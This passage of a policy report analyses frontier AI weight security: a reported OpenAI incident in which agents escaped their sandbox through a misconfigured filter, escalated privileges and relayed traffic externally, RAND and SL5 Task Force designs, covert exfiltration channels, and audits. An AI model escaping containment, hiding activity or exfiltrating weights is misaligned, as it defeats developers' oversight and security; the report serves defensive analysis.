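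The September failure differed from the earlier ones because the rule applied but the filter enforcing it was misconfigured. The automated pipelines that OpenAI described in 2024 can undo an unapproved change, but they don't help if the mistake is in the expected configuration. A month before the failure, OpenAI had described a network designed to survive a single compromise. A wrong setting isn't a compromise in the sense OpenAI meant, but it was enough to give a model some internet access.

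So the 2024 statement was probably accurate for most of the network but less reassuring than it sounded. The October findings support this reading, since almost every approved service that OpenAI's agents attacked had an exploitable weakness. The security of an egress allowlist depends more on the number and quality of the services on it than on the default. OpenAI has still not published how many services are on its allowlist.

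These weaknesses could also help someone steal model weights. A criminal who got malicious code into a research job could have attacked the same package server in July, and with a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, he wouldn't have needed that skill himself. RAND bases its security levels on attackers' staff, time and money, and models like these reduce how much of each an attacker needs.

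### Whether the weights were at risk

OpenAI's July post, including its July 28 and 29 updates, doesn't mention model weights. OpenAI says the models were fixated on finding solutions to their test, and nothing in the post suggests that they looked for weights or copied any. But they did gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine, as a thief would. OpenAI didn't say whether the systems they reached held weights or credentials for accessing stored weights. It said the models used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data, but didn't specify what the data was.

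OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* divides the company's plan for hardening its research infrastructure into network and access protections, confined execution, automated security tests, and monitoring, with no separate heading for weights. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that analyzed the models' behavior, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, and they focused on how the agents worked together.

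OpenAI's July post doesn't mention weights, but this is weak evidence about whether the models could have reached them. OpenAI had little reason to mention weights if the models never came near them, and if a path existed, it had a good security reason not to describe it. The later encryption of Astra's checkpoints doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI attributes its first round of stricter controls to the July incident and the further strengthening to Astra's own hacking ability. A statement that the compromised machines had no route to weight storage would have answered the question without helping an attacker much.

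## RAND's 2026 design for a data center that resists state attackers

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5, the highest level on its security scale, was not yet possible and might take five years of work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out an SL5 design for the narrower task of running finished models in a building made only for that purpose. RAND says proven technologies are enough to build such a data center today.

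Much of the change comes from narrowing the task. RAND's 2024 warning was about models that interact with the internet, whereas the new facility has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints rule out most ordinary uses and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also urges companies and governments to begin detailed design and prototyping, so "today" refers to the available technology, not to an existing building that someone could copy.

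### Removing features instead of adding controls

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from a March talk, describes how to design such a facility. Comer works at RAND, and the slides probably come from the same project. The two engineers began with the losses they wanted to prevent and drew a generic data center. They then cut every step and feature that its purpose didn't require, before defining how the remaining parts must behave. Their five main decisions appear below, along with this report's interpretation of how each would likely affect theft.

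| Topic | Decision | Likely effect on theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tolerates delays; works intermittently | Operators can shut it down whenever something looks wrong |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No remote logins and no stream of updates to corrupt |
| Design approach | Custom, for one purpose | Fewer functions that an attacker can misuse |
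| Material flow | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer chances to bring in a doctored drive or part |
| People | Minimal presence on site | Fewer insiders who can touch the machines |

Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside". The July 2026 incident at OpenAI supports this conclusion, since a facility with fixed software doesn't need a package server like the one the models escaped through. The intermittent operation fits less well with RAND's recommendation for emergency response, because people in an emergency can't always wait for an answer.

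### Zones, one-way links and proofs

RAND's architecture has three main ingredients: strict partitioning, data diodes, and formally verified protocols for passing messages between the partitions.

Partitioning divides the facility into zones, so that an attacker who takes over the machines that handle user requests doesn't also gain control of the machines that hold weights. A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Commonly, one end of an optical fiber has a light transmitter and the other has only a receiver. An attacker who steals an administrator's password can change a firewall's rules, but can't reverse a diode, because the receiving end has no hardware for transmitting. The sender therefore gets no confirmation that a message arrived. Most internet software relies on such confirmations, so each end needs special programs that, for example, send everything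 twice.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. These proofs take a lot of work, which is another reason to remove features. Engineers can realistically verify a small program that accepts short text messages, but probably not a package server with all its supporting software. The proof also covers only what is in the specification, so a verified program may still do something the engineers forgot to forbid.

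### A question's path through such a facility

A facility with three zones shows how these elements work together, though it is a simplified example and not RAND's floor plan. The request zone holds user accounts and incoming questions, the model zone holds the weights and the processors that run them, and the answer zone holds finished text on its way out. One diode leads from the request zone to the model zone, and another from the model zone to the answer zone.

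When an intelligence analyst types a question, software in the request zone checks that she has permission to ask it, converts it to plain text of limited length and sends it over the first diode. An attacker who has taken over the request zone can send anything through this diode, but the weights can't come back through it because the far end has no transmitter.

In the model zone, a small verified program discards anything that isn't a properly formed question and passes the rest to the processors. A carefully written question in the correct format might still exploit a flaw in the much larger program that runs the model and holds the weights in memory. Software that doesn't change gives the attacker fewer flaws to find, but a known flaw stays until someone brings a new version into the building.

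The answer then crosses the second diode, where weights could leave over the network because the diode permits outward traffic. A verified checker can require plain text, but it can't tell whether the text is a real answer or an encoded piece of the model. The remaining protection is a cap on volume. RAND's 2024 SL5 benchmark allowed 50 gigabytes to leave the isolated network each month. At that rate, copying a 1-terabyte model would take 20 months, or about five and a half weeks if the thief first compressed it 16-fold.

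A facility with few users can set a much lower cap. For example, one that sends 10,000 answers a day of at most 4 kilobytes each, or roughly 700 words, would release no more than 40 megabytes a day. At that rate, a thief who replaced every answer with stolen data would need 68 years to take the full model or a little over four years to take the compressed one, and the analysts would notice that they had stopped getting answers. OpenAI's public service couldn't operate under either limit. At roughly 4 terabytes of text a day, the volume implied by the corrected estimate from Rinberg and colleagues, it would use up RAND's monthly 50 gigabytes in about 18 minutes.

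A thief can also hide data outside the text. A compromised machine might send one answer slightly early to signal a 1 and the next slightly late to signal a 0. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that erases such timing signals, along with analog ones and data hidden in the headers that network protocols attach to messages. The proposal is meant to let an outside auditor check what a data center has been computing, using taps on every wire leaving it to record a fingerprint of the traffic. The gateway would also be useful against a thief, since a volume cap doesn't count data sent through these hidden channels.

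The diodes don't protect against people who enter the building, and someone has to bring in the weights, replace failed disks and repair machines. Restricting inputs and keeping the staff small reduce the opportunities for an attack, but the facility's security still depends on the few people who have access.

### Why research needs a different design

RAND's facility works because its operators can decide in advance what the software will do and what will come out, which researchers can't do. Researchers change their code daily, which already makes it hard to approve programs for encrypted training. Their work would stop if the software couldn't change, and would nearly stop if each new version needed a week-long proof.

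The volume of output is also an obstacle. A hypothetical model with 100 layers might produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer for every token. An interpretability researcher who recorded them all for a 1,000-token document would have 2 gigabytes of data, and 25 such documents would use up RAND's monthly allowance. A training run spread across several buildings has to send far more data than that between them.

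Existing security standards offer limited help. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that the most commonly used ones were not designed for AI training.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft for research networks

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to design SL5 for research. It is a preliminary draft from March by the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that Lisa Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner, and it covers training, fine-tuning and interpretability as well as inference. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

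RAND's 2026 design air-gaps the whole research network from the outside world, though the network may connect several sites through encrypted links. Within the network, the design separates weight enclaves from everything else, and every task that touches the most sensitive weights takes place in one of these enclaves.

| | Weight enclave | Rest of the air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | The protected models and all systems that read their weights | Research tools, staff workstations and lower-risk models |
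| What code may run | Only code that has passed testing and carries a signature | Unreviewed code too, in confined environments |
| Interactive coding | Prohibited | Permitted |
| Outbound data | Hardware caps the rate | No outside connections; encrypted links between sites |
| Location | One building per enclave | May span several sites |

A researcher can write and run code quickly outside the enclave, perhaps on a smaller model. To run it on the protected model, she has to submit a finished program, wait for testing and a signature, and keep the results within the output cap. She can't open a session next to the weights and look around, which seriously hampers debugging.

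Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within the cap, such as doing the analysis inside the enclave and sending out only aggregated results. The enclave could also remove the model's written reasoning before sending out an answer. A protected model could send out a short research plan for less capable models to follow. The draft calls for other controls where the weights aren't much larger than the output that has to leave.

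Anthropic's 2025 limits were meant to buy time to detect a theft, whereas RAND's cap should make copying the full weights take too long to be worth attempting, even if nobody notices. But RAND lets each company set the cap, and one set too high would also only buy time.

The design is also meant to contain models that break out of their sandboxes, as OpenAI's did. Experiments written by AI run outside the enclaves, so code that escapes its sandbox there still has no internet connection, and another barrier should separate it from the weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a kind of insider but have not yet added controls specific to them.

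Moving large files is the most awkward part of the design. Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to each other, and anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. RAND acknowledges that this may make training across several sites infeasible. Processors normally exchange updates at every training step. RAND suggests that separate sites could run reinforcement learning and exchange updates once a day by drive, but calls the idea speculative.

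The data center also has to take in outside data. Under the draft, all of it would stay in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people would review whatever the screening flags. The screening is meant to catch poisoned training data and text written to manipulate a model, but the authors say no available detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

### Whether anyone could build it in time

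The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The target date has stayed roughly the same since Thiergart's May 2025 FAR.AI talk, *Security*, when the goal was three years away and the group had about 40 members. By March 2026, its technical track alone had 100 members.

The enclave may still be ready too late. The draft is mainly intended for a company close to fully automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. A company that reached that point before its enclave was ready would have to train and run its most valuable model on a less secure network. Moving the weights into the enclave afterwards wouldn't recover a copy that had already been stolen.

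Chips are one reason for the long preparation. Thiergart and colleagues want AI processors that keep data secret even from the computer that controls them and that resist physical tampering. They say NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its protection partly depends on the main processor, and that commercial chipmakers' threat models leave out physical attacks. Current chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations into a forbidden one. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company has to press its suppliers for them long before it needs them. RAND's claim that a facility could be built today is easier to believe if the design relies mostly on walls, guards and one-way links, since its security then depends less on the chips.

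Staff are another difficulty. The draft requires two cleared people to be present in the protected areas at all times, and anyone else, including a repair technician, needs an escort. But a private company can't investigate its employees the way a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting could ever be enough against a state willing to spend years placing an agent.

A diode or a bandwidth cap doesn't help much if a supplier has hidden a radio transmitter in the power equipment, so RAND's draft calls for shielded rooms and for checks on components before installation. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither existing data centers nor AI labs were secure enough to keep weights from state attackers. It also warned that China makes many of the generators, transformers and other parts that data centers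 need, and could slow their delivery. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* asks the US government to map these supply chains and discourage Chinese sourcing.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. He treats SL5 as more than one company can manage alone. Like the Task Force, he wants to create the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to use it yet. This is a sensible hedge because SL5 would hinder research, but having the option does not protect the weights unless someone uses it. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), gave the draft a slot at a July workshop on data center security, which does not amount to an endorsement.

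Neither design protects a model that a company sells through ordinary cloud servers, because copies of the model are then kept outside the secure building. The Task Force's network contains no system that the public can reach, and RAND's facility suits a small number of users who can wait. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to earn more of their value from research inside the company than from customers. If so, a company could keep its best model in the enclave and sell a weaker one. Otherwise, SL5 means giving up much of the revenue that pays for the model.

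OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not mention data diodes or formally verified protocols in their main public accounts of how they protect weights. They also do not describe a hardware cap on everything leaving a weight enclave, or a ban on interactive coding near the weights. The companies know of these ideas, since the draft's acknowledgments list the head of security at OpenAI, the deputy head at Anthropic and a former head at Google DeepMind, with a note that being listed does not mean agreement.

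## Who has checked the companies' claims

Several organizations have graded OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, but most worked from the companies' own documents. Some also sent questionnaires or interviewed people in the industry. A few outsiders have had access to internal models, records or machines. Most of those who published their findings studied how models behave, which is little help in judging whether a thief could copy the weights.

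### Ratings of the published policies

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, gives enough detail in its ratings to show how it scored security. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' safety policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A practice scores from 0 percent if it is absent from the policy to 100 percent if it is covered to the highest standard, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

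Anthropic scored 34 percent overall, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have reached 51 percent.

The order is different for the security scores. Google DeepMind got 75 percent for describing how well protected its weights should be, because its policy refers to RAND's levels and gives reasons for each choice. OpenAI got 10 percent because it declined to say how much protection would be enough.

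Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40 percent for the security measures themselves. Anthropic had described its ASL-2 measures in detail but its ASL-3 measures only in terms of outcomes. OpenAI had given details for models with High capability but not for those with Critical capability. Amazon came first with 74 percent. It had given nearly three pages of specifics, such as the encryption standards it uses.

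Scores were lower for evidence that the measures are good enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 25 percent because they tested their security but hadn't shown that it would meet their stated goals. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned having outsiders verify this, and each scored 25 percent for doing so. Anthropic planned independent audits but didn't require them. OpenAI required them for models rated High but gave no details for those rated Critical.

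These results are out of date for two of the three companies. Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and they finished before Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is still its public standard. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

Amazon's high score reflects written commitments specific enough to hold the company to. An outsider could check, for example, whether Amazon uses the encryption it named in its three pages. But the score doesn't show that Amazon's weights are harder to steal than Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that doesn't keep its promises. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the evaluation results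 it had committed to share.

They also check whether a policy contains a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company that published its egress bandwidth limit would deserve credit for precision even if the limit were 1 gigabit per second, a rate at which a 1-terabyte model could be copied out in 2.2 hours.

SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. G42 got the highest score for its security goal, 90 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role. It doesn't affect the other companies' scores, but it is a reason to be careful with G42's top score.

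METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of the 12 policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, covered the security of model weights. The exception was the Korean company Naver's. Protecting weights has therefore become a standard promise, but the count includes vague policies as well as detailed ones. It includes OpenAI's even though SaferAI gave that policy 10 percent for its security goal.

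AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, applies a much stricter test, close to the definition of SL5. It rates companies on whether they are preparing to protect their weights and code from top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, by the time AI greatly speeds up research. On July 13, 2025, Google DeepMind scored 5 percent, Anthropic 3 percent and OpenAI 0 percent.

Those scores mean that Stein-Perlman found almost no public evidence of preparation for the hardest case, not that the companies had almost no security. He calls the scores "largely judgment calls" and stands by his descriptions more than his numbers, so the gap between 3 and 5 percent means little. He last updated the site in September 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their security in 2026.

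In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), Stein-Perlman examined the evidence behind some of the companies' claims. Four companies had said their best models might help with biological weapons, and that they had responded with security measures and safeguards against misuse by customers. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their misuse safeguards were robust. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its own.

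Safeguards against misuse are easier to check than weight security because anyone with an account can try to get a forbidden answer out of a model. An outsider who tried to reach the weights without the company's permission, even as a test, would be committing a crime.

### What a questionnaire adds

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks, combines public documents with answers from the companies. The latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded the companies on topics within their expertise, and the institute averaged the grades.

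Anthropic received a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), OpenAI a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind a C (2.01). Their safety frameworks alone received a B-, a C+ and a C, respectively.

The framework grades take into account what each company's policy promises about securing weights, such as Google DeepMind's recommended security levels. But the institute says it can't assess practices such as how much a company invests in protecting its weights, because companies rarely disclose this. It also says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic's "C+" therefore doesn't mean that anyone has checked its security against theft.

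All three companies answered the institute's questionnaire. Sixteen of its 35 questions were about whistleblowing, and the rest were about outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. A questionnaire can bring out facts that a company hasn't published, and a company that lies risks being contradicted by its own staff. But the company chooses what to say, and the institute cannot verify the answers.

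Interviews can be more candid, and participants in RAND's 2024 interviews openly disagreed about which controls work. But RAND used the interviews to describe the industry's problems in general, so readers can't learn from them what any one company had in place.

| Assessment | Date of evidence | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Policies from 2025 | Overall quality of the written policy | 34% | 33% | 20% |
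| METR | December 2025 | Whether the policy covers weight security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | Preparation for the most capable attackers | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | Safety practices, including written promises on weight security | C+ | C | C |

### What certificates test

A company that wants to reassure business customers usually gets a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Both require an outside auditor to examine the company's practices, so they are better evidence than a policy. Anthropic listed both when it activated ASL-3.

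For a SOC 2 report, the company describes a system and the controls that protect it. An accounting firm then judges whether the controls are suitably designed to meet general security criteria. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, for example by sampling access requests and checking that each has a recorded approval.

ISO 27001 requires a company to identify the risks to its information, decide how to deal with each one, and keep reviewing the results. The company also goes through a reference list of controls and justifies any it leaves out. The certifier checks that the company has this process and follows it.

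These audits can find accounts that nobody closed when an employee left, or reviews that have stopped. Such lapses help thieves, so the audits have some value for protecting weights too.

Neither standard specifies what kind of attacker a system must withstand. The company also decides which systems the audit covers, so a report on its customer-facing service may leave out its research clusters. If the company says it limits outbound traffic, the auditor checks that a limit exists and stays on. A specialist would have to judge whether the limit is low enough to stop a thief who can compress the weights 16-fold, and neither standard requires that assessment.

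Another weakness is that auditors check only a sample of records. This lets them estimate how often a control fails, but they can miss the rare failure that an attacker looks for. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company granted access to weights 400 times in a year, and 4 of those grants skipped the second approver. An auditor who checks 25 grants at random has a 77 percent chance of seeing none of the four.

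To find out whether a given attacker could steal the weights, someone has to imitate that attacker, which is realistic for some of RAND's security levels. An AI company could hire a team as capable as the outside attackers at SL3. It could also give a tester an ordinary researcher's account to see what an insider could take.

An SL5 attack could take years and a leading state's resources, so nobody can rehearse one. Experts would instead have to judge the security design, test its parts separately, and accept some doubt.

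### Outsiders who have seen more

All three companies report penetration tests of their systems, but their main accounts of their security don't include the results. The public therefore learns only that the tests took place, though the testers may know a great deal about how well the weights are protected.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the group had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies also gave METR nonpublic information, such as how they used these models themselves. METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date.

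METR studied what the models could do, whether they shared their developers' goals, and how the companies monitored them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. This matters for weight security because a model that can hide its activity might also be able to copy files. But a rogue deployment can run on the company's own machines without any weights leaving the network, so the finding is not a test of egress controls or of access to stored checkpoints.

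METR and Redwood Research, which reported in August 2026 on OpenAI's July incident, had a narrower assignment. OpenAI asked them to examine only the week of the attack, so they could reconstruct what the agents had done. The assignment did not include looking for other ways through the research network or finding out whether any of them led to model weights.

Google has tried an arrangement that lets outsiders evaluate a model without getting its weights or giving Google their prompts in advance. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested how safely Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responds to a set of unused prompts. Both parties first approved the code that would run and used hardware attestation to confirm it. The encrypted weights and prompts then entered a secure enclave at Google,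 and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts.

The pilot adds to the evidence that Google can use confidential computing for its own weights, but it involved one of Google's smaller models. AVERI was also measuring harmful answers and didn't try to break into the enclave.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company for an extended time. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Both men promised future access, so this measure counts as planned.

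Embedded evaluators could learn much more than a visitor who sees a prepared presentation. They could watch how staff handle an exception, or notice that an approver accepts every request within seconds. How much they help secure the weights will depend on their instructions and expertise. An evaluator assigned to study models may never see the rules on the storage servers, and a specialist in AI behavior may not know what to look for there.

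### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and signing the EU's code of practice is one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code requires signatories to keep the risk of theft of, or unauthorized access to, their models and physical infrastructure at an acceptable level. They must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, then adopt measures that meet it. The listed measures cover unreleased weights, access through software interfaces, insider threats and checks that the security works.

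The security goal is the most useful part of the code. Anthropic's own policy no longer lists attackers, but the code still calls for the company to name them in its security goal. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so officials may be able to read a security goal that the public cannot.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can formally request information from a company. It could ask how many people can copy the weights, which data centers hold them, and what the last penetration test found. Outsiders have been unable to get these answers for any of the three companies. But the answers would come from the company itself, so the Commission would still need technical experts to check them.

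American states rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 also require companies to publish and follow such a framework.

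California lets each company choose its level of protection. A company with weak security could comply by publishing an accurate description of it, although doing so might be embarrassing.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small next to the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. It also gives companies a reason to make vaguer commitments, because a promise that "at most 20 people can copy the weights" is easier to break, and to prove broken, than "we restrict access appropriately." Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but argue that this is the accountability such policies are supposed to provide.

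Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028, which could be the first regular outside checks that companies can't choose to skip. Their value for weight security will depend on what the auditors check. If a framework promises "strict access controls", an auditor could confirm that a document with that title exists, review a sample of access requests, or try to obtain the weights with an ordinary employee's account. Only the last test would show much about whether the weights could be stolen.

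### Secrecy and the confidential audit

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything about their defenses. OpenAI withholds details of its detection tools because an attacker could use them to evade those tools. Anthropic has redacted its caveats to some controls, and a public list of them would show a thief where to start. Even a harmless-looking fact can help an attacker. If a company says that exactly two people approve each request for weights, an attacker knows how many accounts to take over.

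But a company can also stay silent about a control, such as a bandwidth limit, because it is weak, and outsiders can't tell whether that is the reason. Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish strong practices with little documentation from detailed promises with poor follow-through. They add that audits can hold a company accountable even where it hasn't made firm public commitments, because the auditor checks what the company actually does.

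An auditor can read everything in confidence and publish only a short statement of scope and result. The statement could name the auditor and the systems examined, give the date and length of the test, describe the kind of attacker the testers imitated and the access they started with, and say whether they reached the weights. This information wouldn't show an attacker which security controls to avoid. Google has already accepted something similar for its private AI service. NCC Group's public review of that service stated its conclusions and what it had left out.

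The statement "an outside firm found no path to the weights" can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the scope of the test. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a reader thinks a company's network is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a long test that starts from an employee's account, testers would break into a weak network 80 percent of the time and a strong one 10 percent of the time. If they fail, the reader should be about 82 percent confident that the network is strong. In a short test from outside, they might break into a weak network only 20 percent of the time and a strong one 2 percent of the time. If they fail, the reader should be only about 55 percent confident.

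A verdict that the testers succeeded could still help attackers. The company can reduce this risk by fixing the flaw, then waiting a few months to publish. A separate problem is that a company could commission several audits and publish only the best one, so it should announce each audit before the result is known. The verdict will also go out of date. OpenAI's September incident came from one wrong setting in a network filter, and an audit a month earlier might have found nothing wrong.

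An auditor that gets most of its income from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to outside evaluators. A published audit of weight security could disclose the same ties without revealing anything about the defenses.

The auditor's full report on how to reach the weights would also be dangerous, because it would be close to a plan for stealing them. The AVERI pilot's method doesn't solve this problem. An enclave can run a fixed set of questions on a model without revealing either side's secrets, but a person who tests a network has to see it. The company would have to vet a limited number of testers and keep their notes on its own premises. Companies already take this risk when they hire penetration testers, and publishing the scope and verdict adds little to it.
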